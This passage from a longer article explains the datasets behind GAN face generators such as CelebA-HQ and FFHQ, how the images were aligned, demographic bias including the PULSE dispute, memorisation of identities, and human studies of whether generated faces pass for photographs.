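| CelebA-HQ | Progressive GAN, 2017 | 30,000 | 1024×1024 | Generating faces |
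| FFHQ | StyleGAN, 2018 | 70,000 | 1024×1024 | Generating faces |

### The first three collections

The Toronto Face Database combines faces from several older, mostly public databases. *Deep Mixtures of Factor Analysers* (2012) gives the original size as 108×108 pixels and reduces the images to 48×48 or 24×24. *Discovering Hidden Factors of Variation in Deep Networks* (2014) gives a total of 102,236 images, while *Deep Facial Expression Recognition* (2018) gives 112,234. Both report that 4,178 are labeled with one of seven expressions, such as anger or surprise.

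These faces were already aligned. According to *Do Deep Neural Networks Learn Facial Action Units When Doing Expression Recognition?* (2015), the eyes are the same distance apart and at the same height in every picture. The 2014 GAN therefore did not have to learn to generate faces at different positions in a photograph.

DCGAN's faces were less uniform. Radford and colleagues used a face detector to draw a box around each face, and otherwise only rescaled the pixel values. A detector's box roughly centers the face but doesn't correct a tilted head. The dataset had about 350,000 boxes from 10,000 people, an average of about 35 per person. They removed some 275,000 near-duplicates from their 3 million bedroom photographs, but they mention no such step for the faces.

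Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) introduced CelebA in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*. They wanted to recognise traits such as a pointy nose or a smile without first aligning the face, because alignment often failed on ordinary photographs. The dataset covers 10,177 people, with about 20 photographs each, according to *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, the official page from their laboratory, MMLAB, at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Every image has 40 yes-or-no labels and five marked points on the face. The laboratory took the pictures from the internet, does not own them and allows their use only for non-commercial research.

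Many researchers use a version of CelebA with 178×218-pixel images, the size given in *Sequential Flow Straightening for Generative Modeling* (2024). These are too small to train a generator at 1024×1024, so Karras and colleagues went back to the original files.

### Making CelebA-HQ

Some of the original CelebA files show crowds, and others show only part of a face. Karras and colleagues processed each file as follows:

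1. A neural network removed the blocky damage that JPEG compression leaves.
2. A second network enlarged the picture four times in each direction.
3. A program extended the picture beyond its edges by mirroring it, then blurred the added area so that it looked like an out-of-focus background.
4. The program used the marked positions of the eyes and mouth to choose a square, rotated if necessary.
5. It resized the square to 4096×4096 pixels and then reduced it to 1024×1024.

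In step 4, $e_0$ and $e_1$ are the positions of the eyes and $m_0$ and $m_1$ the corners of the mouth. The formulas are

$$x' = e_1 - e_0, \qquad y' = \tfrac{1}{2}(e_0 + e_1) - \tfrac{1}{2}(m_0 + m_1)$$

$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}(e_0 + e_1) - 0.1\,y', \qquad s = \max(4.0\,|x'|,\; 3.6\,|y'|)$$

where $c$ is the centre of the square and $s$ the length of its side. Positions count pixels from the left edge and from the top edge.

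Suppose the eyes are at (100, 100) and (160, 100) and the corners of the mouth at (110, 170) and (150, 170). The vector between the eyes is $x' = (60, 0)$. The midpoint of the eyes is (130, 100) and that of the mouth is (130, 170), so the vector from mouth to eyes is $y' = (0, -70)$. The centre of the crop is (130, 100) − 0.1 × (0, −70) = (130, 107), slightly below the eyes. Its side is the larger of 4 × 60 = 240 and 3.6 × 70 = 252, so the program cuts out a square 252 pixels wide.

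Another formula sets the square's tilt by combining the direction of the eye line with the direction perpendicular to $y'$. Both are horizontal here, so the square stays upright.

Taking the larger of two lengths keeps the crop size steady when a head turns. If this person turned sideways until the eyes appeared only 30 pixels apart, the first length would drop to 120, but the distance from eyes to mouth would hardly change, so the side would stay at about 252.

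The square spans pixels 4 to 256 across and −19 to 233 down. The top 19 rows lie outside the photograph, so the mirrored and blurred padding fills them. In the finished portrait, the eyes are about 390 and 634 pixels from the left edge and 484 from the top. A face twice as large in the original photograph would give a square twice as large, and its eyes would end up in the same places.

If these positions refer to the original file, the camera recorded only 252×252 = 63,504 pixels of this portrait, while the finished image has 1,048,576. A network therefore estimated about 15 of every 16 pixels. The estimated share varies from picture to picture, since an original with the eyes 240 pixels apart would contain nearly enough recorded pixels for the whole portrait.

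The network that enlarged the photographs was also trained adversarially, like a GAN. Progressive GAN therefore learned pores and hairs partly from another network's output, which its discriminator was trained to classify as real. Karras and colleagues describe the processing openly, but people who called the results photorealistic were often comparing them with images that were partly synthetic too.

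The program processed all 202,599 images and ranked them by their power spectrum, which measures how much brightness varies at each scale, from broad shading to fine texture. Sharp photographs vary at every scale, while blurred ones lack fine variation and scans from printed magazines vary strongly in a few directions because of the dot pattern. Karras and colleagues kept the best 30,000 because that number "appeared to yield the best results". They therefore chose the size of the training set partly by how well the GAN did, which is reasonable engineering but makes CelebA-HQ a favourable test.

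### Collecting FFHQ

The photographs in FFHQ came from Flickr, a photo-sharing site. According to Nvidia's *FFHQ dataset*, software found and aligned the faces using 68 points on each, automatic filters removed unsuitable pictures, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk removed statues, paintings and photographs of photographs. The description doesn't mention using a neural network to enlarge the images, but the software blurred and padded the edges where a face was close to the border.

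Karras and colleagues write that FFHQ varies much more than CelebA-HQ in age, ethnicity and background, and has many more glasses, sunglasses and hats. This affects the comparison between the 2017 and 2018 panels of the face progression image. StyleGAN's uncurated grid includes convincing glasses and hats partly because of its training photographs, since a GAN trained on few hats has little chance to learn them.

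Progressive GAN's FID was nearly the same on CelebA-HQ and FFHQ, so FFHQ's more varied photographs did not by themselves produce a much worse score. StyleGAN even scored better on FFHQ.

Nvidia collected only photographs with licences that allow free use, at least for non-commercial purposes. In *FFHQ Dataset*, a critical review for the project Exposing.ai, Harvey (2023) objects that neither the photographers nor the people in the pictures had agreed to this use. He counts 67,646 photographs from 14,522 Flickr accounts. By August 2023 their owners had deleted 7,734 of them or made them private (about 11%), but Nvidia's copy still contained them. Nvidia offers to remove pictures on request, but this does not affect copies others have already downloaded or generators already trained on the pictures.

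### Why alignment makes the task easier

Alignment removes kinds of variation that a generator would otherwise have to learn. If a face could appear at 50 horizontal positions, 50 vertical positions, 10 sizes and 10 angles, it would have 250,000 possible arrangements, which alignment reduces to one.

The networks can also learn different rules for different parts of the image. StyleGAN starts every picture from the same 4×4 grid, so one cell can always correspond to the area around the left eye. The discriminator can likewise check for an eye where an eye should be.

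The best test of how much alignment matters would train the same GAN on the same people, aligned and unaligned. *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks*, the 2021 paper on StyleGAN3, comes close. To make the unaligned version of FFHQ, the researchers cut the faces out of the original Flickr photographs again, without rotating them and with a random shift of the square. The shift has a standard deviation of a fifth of the square's width, about 205 pixels in a 1024×1024 image, so the eyes can be almost anywhere. These are the FID scores:

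| Generator | Aligned FFHQ | Unaligned FFHQ | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 2.70 | 3.79 | 40% |
| StyleGAN3, designed for shifts | 2.79 | 3.67 | 32% |
| StyleGAN3, designed for shifts and rotations | 3.07 | 3.66 | 19% |

All three generators did worse on unaligned faces. The comparison is imperfect because each column measures distance from a different set of real images, and the unaligned crops contain more background. Even so, by 2021 StyleGAN2 had a better FID on unaligned faces than the original StyleGAN had reached on aligned ones, so alignment was no longer necessary for a good score.

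StyleGAN3 was designed mainly to stop details from sticking to fixed pixel positions, the fault that made teeth stay in place while a head turned. In StyleGAN3, the details move with the face. FID does not measure this because it is computed on still images, so StyleGAN3 looks like a small improvement in the table, or none on aligned faces.

### Bedrooms, cars and cats

Karras and colleagues tried both of their face systems on other subjects. In 2017 they trained a separate Progressive GAN for each of the 30 categories of LSUN, a large collection of photographs of rooms, buildings, vehicles, animals and other objects. They wrote that the overall quality was high, though some categories worked better than others. They noted that the generator failed to capture simple facts about objects, such as that some are straight rather than curved. Most categories had 100,000 photographs, which they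 called a very limited amount.

In 2018 they trained StyleGAN on three LSUN categories:

| Subject | Image size | Photographs processed in training, with repeats | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrooms | 256×256 | 70 million | 2.65 |
| Cars | 512×384 | 46 million | 3.27 |
| Faces (FFHQ) | 1024×1024 | 25 million | 4.40 |
| Cats | 256×256 | 70 million | 8.53 |

The cats' score is more than three times the bedrooms' score, with the same image size and length of training. Karras and colleagues attribute this to the wide variation in pose, zoom and background among the cat photographs. Alignment fixes the zoom of a face and much of its position, and a human head doesn't bend the way a cat's body does. When they changed only the random noise in the generator, the cats' paws moved. The noise was therefore controlling the position of a paw as it does the position of a hair, as a detail that can vary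 without changing the overall picture.

StyleGAN's lower FID on bedrooms does not show that it made better bedrooms than faces. FID measures the distance to each category's photographs, and many of the bedroom photographs had severe compression damage. StyleGAN reproduced the damage, which lowers FID but makes the pictures worse. The image sizes and training lengths also differ. The classifier used to compute FID was trained to distinguish several cat breeds but had no category for human faces, so it may be more sensitive to flaws in cats than in faces.

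### From one subject to a thousand

Training a separate generator for each subject is much easier than training one network to generate every subject. The usual test of the harder task is ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, from dog breeds to burgers. StyleGAN performed badly on it. Sauer, Schwarz and Geiger (2022) rebuilt StyleGAN3 for this task in *StyleGAN-XL* and reached an FID of 2.30 at 256×256 pixels, compared with 6.95 for BigGAN.

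To generate the varied photographs of ImageNet, StyleGAN-XL needed several things that the face generators had done without. Its generator was told which category to draw. Its discriminator worked on features from pretrained image classifiers instead of learning its own from scratch. The generator was also about three times as large as StyleGAN3's, and its training brought back progressive growing, which StyleGAN2 had dropped for faces.

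Some of the improvement in FID may come from the classifiers, because FID also relies on ImageNet features and can overstate the quality of such a GAN's images, as it did on faces. The result still shows that the StyleGAN family could generate much more than faces by 2022. But this took more than three years and considerable outside help, so the quality of the 2018 faces was a poor guide to what one GAN could do with arbitrary subjects at the time.

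### Common faults inside the portraits

Alignment fixes the eyes and mouth but leaves the rest of the picture free to vary, and most of the well-known faults are there. The artist Kyle McDonald described several of them in *How to recognize fake AI-generated images* (2018), shortly before StyleGAN came out. The explanations in this list are plausible but largely untested:

- Backgrounds melt into shapes that resemble no real place. Every photograph has a different background, and much of the background in the training portraits is out of focus or artificial padding.
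- Earrings do not match, or only one ear has one. Each ear looks right by itself, and a generator has to coordinate two distant parts of the picture to make a pair. Many real photographs also show only one ear.
- Glasses have frames that change shape from one side to the other. Straight and symmetrical objects were already a weakness of Progressive GAN's bedrooms and furniture.
- A second person at the edge of the picture has a distorted face. The program cuts each portrait around one face, so parts of a neighbour's face can appear at any position and size.

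The last fault is a small example of what happens without alignment. The network generates a convincing face in the centre of the picture but fails a few hundred pixels to the side, because it learned to generate faces only in the centre. Such errors have little effect on FID, since most portraits contain no second person.

### Age and ethnicity

Nvidia says that FFHQ inherits all the biases of Flickr. Harvey took age estimates from another research group's extension of the dataset. Dividing each count by the width of its age band gives the average number of faces per year of age:

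| Age | Faces | Share | Faces per year of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 6,753 | 9.7% | 1,126 |
| 6–12 | 3,702 | 5.3% | 617 |
| 12–18 | 2,126 | 3.1% | 354 |
| 18–36 | 34,854 | 50.2% | 1,936 |
| 36–48 | 12,209 | 17.6% | 1,017 |
| 48–60 | 6,991 | 10.1% | 583 |
| 60–100 | 2,836 | 4.1% | 71 |

Half of the faces are between 18 and 36. Toddlers are about three times as common as teenagers, probably because parents post pictures of small children. Only about 4% of the faces are over 60.

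In *Analyzing Demographic Bias in Artificially Generated Facial Pictures*, Salminen, Jung and colleagues (2020) generated 10,000 faces and used software to estimate each one's age, gender and ethnicity. The software labelled 72.6% of the faces as white, 13.8% as Asian, 10.1% as Black and 3.4% as Indian. Young people, and young white women in particular, were the most common. Software like this makes mistakes and its ethnic categories are crude, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the large gap between white faces and the others.

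In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (2022), Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on sets of photographs with different proportions of Black and white faces. The generated faces kept roughly the proportions of the training set, but truncation made racial imbalance worse.

Truncation can make a minority trait rarer. Suppose that one number in the latent code follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that a trait appears when the number is above 1.28, which happens in 10% of faces. Truncation with $\psi = 0.7$ multiplies the number by 0.7, so the trait now needs an original value above 1.83, which occurs in about 3.4% of faces. With $\psi = 0.5$, the share drops to about 0.5%. Real traits depend on many numbers at once, but truncation still makes a minority trait rarer whenever it is far from the average face.

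Truncated faces in figures and on websites may therefore be less diverse than the training photographs.

Maluleke and colleagues also asked people to judge the quality of the generated faces. Faces of each group looked best when the generator had trained on many faces of that group. Overall, the raters preferred generated white faces to generated Black ones, which could reflect the generator, the raters or both. A balanced training set would therefore help but might not remove the whole difference.

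Nvidia's documentation for its *StyleGAN2 pretrained models* lists the use of FFHQ, with its "different ages and races", as the measure taken against unwanted bias. This was an improvement because FFHQ is more varied than CelebA-HQ, but the audits show that the generated faces were still not close to an even representation.

### The PULSE dispute

In June 2020 this imbalance caused a public argument. Menon, Damian and colleagues at Duke University had published *PULSE* (2020), a method for turning a tiny picture of a face into a large, sharp one. PULSE searches the latent codes of a StyleGAN trained on FFHQ for a face that looks like the input when shrunk to the same size, rather than sharpening the input itself.

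Many faces fit the same low-resolution input. In a 16×16 input, each pixel fixes only the average of a 64×64 block of the 1024×1024 portrait. Dark skin in bright light and lighter skin in dim light can give the same average. Salminen and colleagues estimated that the generator makes white faces about seven times as often as Black ones. A search through its codes is therefore more likely to end at a white face.

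A Twitter user gave PULSE a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, and it produced the face of a white man. Other users got similar results with pictures of other non-white people. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that the system was biased because its data were biased, and that the same system trained on photographs from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, then co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, objected that biased datasets do not explain all the harms of machine learning. Researchers also decide what to build, whom to test it on and whether to release it.

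The audits suggest that LeCun's explanation is partly right, but it leaves out the search method. Vincent (2020) reported in *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can't) tell us about AI bias*, published by The Verge, that the artist Mario Klingemann searched StyleGAN with his own program and obtained faces that were not white from the same pixelated picture. The generator could therefore produce suitable faces, but PULSE's search failed to find them. One person's trials with one picture don't show how often a better search would succeed, but they show that the training data alone did not determine the result.

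Menon and colleagues added a section on bias and a model card (a short document that describes a system's limits) to the paper. They acknowledged that PULSE produced white faces much more often than others, and suggested that this bias probably came from StyleGAN's training data. They also stressed that PULSE invents faces and cannot identify a person in a blurred photograph. The output for Obama looked nothing like him, which is good evidence for that last point.

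### Do generated faces belong to real people?

A generator can reproduce a person from its training set without copying a photograph, but the early checks by Goodfellow and colleagues and by Karras and colleagues looked mainly for copied photographs. In 2017 Karras and colleagues used the features of an image classifier to compare the centre of each generated face with the training set, and printed the five closest matches. The generated faces differed visibly from all of them. The test could still miss a repeated identity, because a classifier trained on objects is not designed to recognise the same person in a different pose.

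In *This Face Does Not Exist... But It Might Be Yours!*, Tinsley, Czajka and Flynn (2021) used five face recognition systems to compare StyleGAN2's faces with its training photographs. Some systems detected signs that identities from the training set had passed into the generated faces, but others did not, so the conclusion depends on which system one trusts. Face recognition also makes errors, and among 70,000 photographs some strangers will look alike by chance.

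*This Person (Probably) Exists* (Webster, Rabin and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack that picks out generated faces with the same identity as someone in the training set, even when the picture itself is new. It worked on several face datasets and GANs. People who appeared in many training photographs were at particular risk, even in an otherwise varied dataset.

In *When do GANs replicate?*, Feng, Guo and colleagues (2021) trained BigGAN and StyleGAN2 on datasets of different sizes and found that the share of generated images that copied a whole training image fell exponentially as the dataset grew. Direct copies should therefore be rare with tens of thousands of photographs, which agrees with the nearest-image checks.

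A larger dataset may still repeat the same people. CelebA has about 20 photographs per person. Nvidia made sure FFHQ contains no duplicate images but didn't check for repeated people. The average Flickr account contributed between four and five photographs, and people tend to photograph their own families, so FFHQ probably shows some people more than once, at different ages or on different days.

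## Whether people can tell the faces from photographs

FID compares images using a classifier's features, so it cannot show whether people take a generated face for a photograph. Since 2019, researchers have tested this on thousands of viewers. The rate at which generated faces were taken for photographs ranged from almost zero to higher than the rate for real photographs, depending on the generator, the choice of images and the viewers.

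### The same test for several GANs

The fairest comparison between GANs comes from Stanford, where Zhou, Gordon and colleagues (2019) built a standard test called *HYPE*, short for Human Eye Perceptual Evaluation. Its simpler version works like this:

1. Recruit workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and give them 100 practice images from a mixture of GANs and photographs. Only people who classify at least 65% of each kind correctly may continue.
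2. Draw 5,000 images from the GAN and 5,000 photographs from its training set, without picking the best.
3. Show each of 30 viewers 50 generated images and 50 photographs from these sets, one at a time, with no time limit. Viewers know that half are generated and earn two cents for each correct answer.
4. Calculate the share of wrong answers.

Someone who guesses gets 50% wrong. The error rate can exceed 50% if generated images look more real than the photographs.

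| GAN | Generated faces taken for photographs | Photographs taken for generated | Overall error | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CelebA, 64×64** | | | | |
| StyleGAN with truncation | 62.2% | 39.3% | 50.7% | 131.7 |
| Progressive GAN | 46.2% | 34.4% | 40.3% | 2.5 |
| BEGAN | 6.2% | 13.8% | 10.0% | 67.7 |
| WGAN-GP | 1.7% | 5.9% | 3.8% | 43.6 |
| **FFHQ, 1024×1024** | | | | |
| StyleGAN with truncation | 28.4% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 13.8 |
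| StyleGAN without truncation | 18.5% | 19.5% | 19.0% | 4.4 |

On CelebA, viewers recognised nearly every face from BEGAN and WGAN-GP as generated, but took almost half of Progressive GAN's faces for photographs. The differences between the GANs are far too large to be chance, and they confirm the improvement between 2017 and 2018. All these faces were 64×64 pixels, the size of DCGAN's images, so higher resolution alone does not explain the advance of 2017.

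Much of StyleGAN's 10.4-point lead over Progressive GAN on CelebA may come from truncation, a sampling method that Zhou and colleagues used for StyleGAN but not for Progressive GAN. On FFHQ, truncation alone raised people's error rate for StyleGAN by 8.6 points.

At full size, viewers recognised 72% of StyleGAN's truncated faces and 82% of its untruncated faces as fake. Larger portraits give viewers more hair, teeth and background to inspect, although the two sets of photographs also differ in other ways. By this test, practised viewers with time to look could usually tell the faces at the right-hand end of the face progression image from photographs.

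In a second version of the test, a face appears for between a tenth of a second and a full second, followed by patches of noise that wipe out the afterimage. The exposure shortens while a viewer answers correctly and lengthens after mistakes, until it settles at the shortest time the viewer needs. On FFHQ, that time was 363 milliseconds for StyleGAN with truncation and 241 without. On the small CelebA faces, it was 439 milliseconds for StyleGAN and 364 for Progressive GAN. BEGAN and WGAN-GP ended near 100 milliseconds, the shortest exposure the test allowed.

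HYPE did not include the systems behind the first three panels of the row. They would probably have scored near the bottom, given how easily viewers recognised the faces of early 2017 as fake. HYPE's practice round removed people who were bad at the task, so the general public would probably make more mistakes than the participants did.

### Untrained viewers and StyleGAN2 faces

StyleGAN2 removed the water-drop blobs, leaving viewers fewer obvious faults to find. In *Synthetic faces*, Nightingale, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) selected 400 StyleGAN2 faces, balanced by gender, age and race. For each face, a neural network found the most similar photographs in FFHQ, and the researchers chose a match by hand, avoiding photographs with extra clues such as a complex background or a second person.

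Nightingale and Farid (2022) published all three experiments a year later in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*. Each experiment had different paid participants.

| Experiment | Viewers | Task | Result | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 315 | Classify 128 faces as real or generated, with no time limit | 48.2% correct | 50% |
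| Trained | 219 | The same, after a lesson on common faults and with the right answer after every face | 59.0% correct | 50% |
| Trust | 223 | Rate 128 faces from 1 (very untrustworthy) to 7 (very trustworthy) | Generated 4.82, photographs 4.48 | No difference |

The "untrained" group got a short tutorial with examples of both kinds of face, but still did no better than chance. With the fuller training, viewers got about 12 more answers right out of 128 than they would have by guessing. That is a real improvement, but they still misjudged 41% of faces, so they could not reliably check a profile picture.

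People rated AI-generated faces a third of a point more trustworthy than real ones on a seven-point scale. Scientific American's *Humans Find AI-Generated Faces More Trustworthy Than the Real Thing* quotes Nightingale as saying that the team had expected the opposite. The result concerns first impressions of a face and doesn't show that people would act on that trust, for example by lending the person money.

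"Indistinguishable" in the paper's title applies to the faces on average. Viewers overwhelmingly identified some of the generated faces as fake, and Nightingale told Scientific American that the claim applies to a significant number of the images but not all of them. Average accuracy near 50% can result from faces that nobody can judge, or from a mix of faces that nearly everyone gets right and faces that nearly everyone gets wrong.

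### Generated faces that look more real than photographs

*AI Hyperrealism* (Miller, Steward and colleagues, 2023) separated the answers of Nightingale and Farid's 315 untrained viewers by the race of the face. Viewers judged 69.5% of the generated white faces real, compared with 52.2% of the photographs of white faces. For other faces, the figures were nearly equal, at 50.5% and 51.3%.

Miller and colleagues then showed the white faces to 124 new viewers, all white residents of the United States aged 18 to 50. Each viewer judged 50 generated faces and 50 photographs, with no time limit. They judged 65.9% of the generated faces and 51.1% of the photographs to be real. Overall, they were correct about 43% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

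Researchers often express such results as $d'$ ("d-prime"), which measures how well people separate two kinds of thing, whatever their general leaning towards one answer:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of generated faces that viewers call generated, $F$ is the share of photographs that they call generated, and $z$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at 0. In the new experiment $H$ is 34.1% and $F$ is 48.9%, so $d'$ is −0.41 − (−0.03) = −0.38. Miller and colleagues calculated $d'$ for each viewer and got an average of −0.49. A viewer who guesses has a $d'$ of 0. A negative value means that viewers noticed a difference between the two kinds of face but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

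Four of the five faces that viewers most often judged real were generated, and four of the five they most often judged generated were photographs. Ninety per cent of viewers judged one photograph of a real man to be generated. People who made more mistakes about generated faces were more confident in their answers. The most accurate viewer was right only 80% of the time.

To find out what misled them, Miller and colleagues asked 610 other people to rate the same faces on one of 14 qualities, such as symmetry, attractiveness or how memorable the face was. These raters did not know that any of the faces were generated. Their explanation uses an idea from psychology called face space, in which every face is a point and typical faces cluster around the average one. A generator learns common combinations of features best, so its faces should lie closer to the average. Consistent with this, the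 raters found the generated faces more average, more familiar and more attractive than the photographs, and less memorable.

Viewers then drew the wrong conclusion from some of these differences:

- They took well-proportioned, familiar and unmemorable faces for real people, although these qualities were more typical of the generated faces.
- They correctly became suspicious of attractive and symmetrical faces.
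- They hardly used averageness itself, which would have been a useful clue.

A simple program given only the 14 average ratings of each face classified 94% of the faces correctly. So people had noticed the differences needed to classify most of the faces, but they used them wrongly.

This explains the results for white faces fairly well, but the explanation for the racial difference is less certain. Miller and colleagues report that about 69% of the faces in StyleGAN2's training data were white, and suggest that the generator therefore learned the regularities of white faces best. They did not collect ratings of faces of other races or train a generator on a balanced set, so they have not tested this directly. Truncation would also push faces towards the average, whatever the training data.

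### How the choice of images changes the result

StyleGAN's unselected, untruncated FFHQ faces fooled viewers in the HYPE study 18.5% of the time, while selected white StyleGAN2 faces fooled viewers in Miller's study 65.9% of the time. Better software explains only part of the difference between these rates.

Removing faulty faces before a test can greatly reduce the share that people recognise as generated. Suppose that 30% of a generator's faces have a fault that everyone spots, and that people can only guess about the rest. Viewers would then recognise 30% + 70%/2 = 65% of an unselected batch, but only 50% if a researcher first removed the faulty faces. Nightingale and Farid's set had no generated faces with obvious faults, such as an extra face in the background. Miller and colleagues defend this because people who choose a fake profile picture also throw out the bad ones. That is a fair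 argument about deception, but selection makes the test a poor measure of the generator, for which HYPE's random draws are better.

The choice of photographs also matters, because a photograph with a legible street sign or a friend in the frame is easy to recognise as real. The matching process removed such pictures. Miller and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Shen and colleagues in which generated faces became indistinguishable from photographs only after the researchers removed the background.

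Tucciarelli and colleagues (2022) found in three studies that viewers judged GAN faces to be real more often than photographs. According to Miller and colleagues, however, the faces in that work were chosen because they looked especially realistic, which biases the test towards that result.

The racial mix of the faces in a test changes its overall result. The table combines Miller and colleagues' separate rates for white and other faces in different proportions.

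| Share of white faces in the test | Generated faces judged real | Photographs judged real | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 51.3% | 50% |
| One quarter, as in Nightingale and Farid's set | 55.3% | 51.5% | 48% |
| 72.6%, Salminen and colleagues' estimate of StyleGAN's output | 64.3% | 52.0% | 44% |
| All | 69.5% | 52.2% | 41% |

The second row matches the published 48.2% almost exactly. With the same generator and viewers, a researcher could report that people perform at chance or clearly below it, depending on which faces are in the test.

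### Training viewers

Nightingale and Farid trained people to look for faults in the image. Katie Gray of the University of Reading led a newer study of the same approach, *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (2025). Super-recognisers are people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. The study had 664 participants in total, according to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Faces Fool Most People, But Photo Training Improves Detection* (2025).

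Without training, super-recognisers identified 41% of the generated faces and ordinary viewers 31%, according to the news article *Deceptive faces*. The 31% is far below the 50% expected from guessing, although the article describes both figures as close to chance. Ordinary viewers took more than two thirds of the generated faces for real people, much as in Miller and colleagues' experiment.

A five-minute lesson then covered signs such as missing teeth, uneven skin texture and blurring where the hair meets the face. The lesson improved performance "quite a lot" in both groups, Gray told Live Science in *AI is getting better and better at generating faces*. Super-recognisers kept their advantage, which suggests they rely on something besides these faults.

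A separate study in the *British Journal of Psychology* may have identified the cue super-recognisers use. Dolan (2026) reports in *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* that generated faces tend to be unusually close to the average, and that super-recognisers seem to pick this up without being aware of it. However, the Australian National University's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* describes their advantage as modest.

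*Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (Dawel, George and colleagues, 2026) describes training based on such impressions. The training drew participants' attention to the qualities that had separated generated faces from photographs in the 2023 study, which Dawel also worked on, but did not tell them how to use those qualities. All 45 participants improved on faces they had not seen during training. Mean accuracy nearly doubled, and the best participants made almost no mistakes. A control group that took the test twice without training ruled out practice as the cause, and the researchers repeated the result online.

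The University of Victoria's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud* puts the gain at nearly 30 per cent in less than an hour. If that means percentage points, the two descriptions are consistent only if accuracy started at roughly a third, well below chance, and ended near two thirds. Part of the gain would then come from people learning to reverse a mistaken instinct, which is easier than learning to see something new.

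This result is better than any from lessons about faults, but it comes from a small group and only from StyleGAN faces. The researchers say they still need to find out whether the skill transfers to other generators and how long it lasts. Lessons about faults go out of date sooner, since each new generator removes some of the faults, and Miller and colleagues warned that outdated lessons could make people more overconfident.

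### Faces from newer generators

Most image generators since about 2022 have been diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) compared them with GANs and other methods in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*. More than 1,000 paid participants judged whether each image they saw was generated or came from the training set, giving 207,000 answers across 41 generators.

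Diffusion models fooled people most often on small photographs, ImageNet images and bedrooms. On FFHQ faces at 256×256 pixels, the study found no significant difference between GANs, diffusion models and generators based on transformers (networks that here build an image piece by piece). All three beat variational autoencoders. The study included only nine face generators, and GANs were the only type with more than one entry, so it could have missed a modest difference. GANs stayed competitive on aligned portraits longer than on any other kind of image.

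The finding that generated faces look more real than photographs has not held for every newer generator. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (2026), viewers judged photographs real more often than diffusion-generated faces from four racial groups. The generator and the racial mix both differ from Miller and colleagues' test, so it is hard to say which explains the change.

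StyleGAN generates faces of people who do not exist, so viewers cannot compare them with a face they remember. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) instead used ChatGPT to make pictures of celebrities in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*. In four experiments, viewers could not tell these pictures from photographs. Knowing the celebrity helped only a little, as did seeing other real photographs of the same person alongside. A GAN trained on aligned faces could not generate a chosen celebrity because it has no input for a name.

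### Where FID and viewers disagree

In the HYPE table, truncation raised viewers' error rate for StyleGAN on FFHQ from 19.0% to 27.6% but worsened its FID from 4.4 to 13.8. Viewers see one face at a time, so they don't notice that truncation makes the faces less varied, whereas FID penalises the lost variety.

Zhou and colleagues reported almost no relation between FID and viewers' errors across the six entries in their table, with a rank correlation of −0.03, where −1 would mean perfect agreement. That result depends heavily on StyleGAN's FID of 131.7 on CelebA. Without that entry, the correlation is −0.8. The 131.7 is also suspicious, because the kernel inception distance, a related measure that uses the same classifier, was about ten times better for those images than for BEGAN's. Six entries from two datasets are too few to settle whether FID tracks viewers' errors.

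Stein and colleagues had far more data and got a clearer answer. They found a strong correlation between viewers' errors and the usual Inception-v3 measures only for the small photographs of CIFAR-10. On the larger images, GANs tended to get better FID scores than diffusion models that people found more realistic.

They tested several explanations. One was that diffusion models produced realistic but repetitive images, which would have justified their worse FID scores. On ImageNet, however, GigaGAN (a GAN from 2023) was less varied than most of the diffusion models and still had a better FID. Another was that viewers mistook unusual photographs for fakes, but their errors on real images did not depend on how unusual the images were.

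The remaining possible cause of the mismatch between FID and viewers' judgements was Inception-v3, the classifier FID relies on. Inception-v3 has no category for faces, and Stein and colleagues found that the parts of an FFHQ portrait with the most influence on FID were typically outside the face. When they replaced Inception-v3 with DINOv2, a network trained without labels on a large and varied collection of images, the distance agreed much more closely with viewers' judgements.

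This matters for the StyleGAN ablations, which measure each change mainly by FID. Viewers might have ranked the changes differently, since even removing the visible blobs barely affected the FID.

### What "photorealistic" can mean for these faces

Viewer tests indicate that a single, still, aligned portrait from the 2018 StyleGAN could pass for a photograph if people saw it small or for less than about four tenths of a second. Practised viewers recognised most of the faces as generated when they saw them at full size with unlimited time. StyleGAN2's faces could pass without a time limit, at least when the faces were selected and the viewers were untrained.

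Every GAN face in these tests was still a front-facing portrait of a stranger, cropped in the way the training photographs were. Viewers never had to judge the same invented person in two different pictures, or in motion. The claim also does not extend to other subjects. In HYPE, BigGAN's error rate was about 20% for Samoyed dogs, 7% for French horns and 2% for baseball players, so viewers recognised nearly every generated athlete as fake.

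Viewers in the detection tests knew that some of the faces were generated and were looking for them, which made it harder for a generated face to pass than it would be in everyday life. Miller and colleagues' raters were not told that any faces were generated, though half of the faces they saw came from StyleGAN2. Only 44 raters, about 7%, guessed that any of the faces were artificial.

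## Generated faces found in use

From early 2019, some profile pictures on social networks were GAN faces. Users usually had no warning of this, unlike participants in detection tests. The evidence comes from individual cases, where something other than the picture often raised suspicion first, and from two attempts to count GAN faces on Twitter.

### This Person Does Not Exist

In February 2019 Philip Wang put Nvidia's StyleGAN face generator on a website called This Person Does Not Exist. The page showed one generated face and replaced it at every refresh, according to PetaPixel's *This Website Generates AI Portraits of People Who Don’t Exist* (2019). Wang wrote that he was paying for the site himself to raise public awareness of the technology. The site switched to StyleGAN2 soon after that system came out (Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues, *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World*, 2024).

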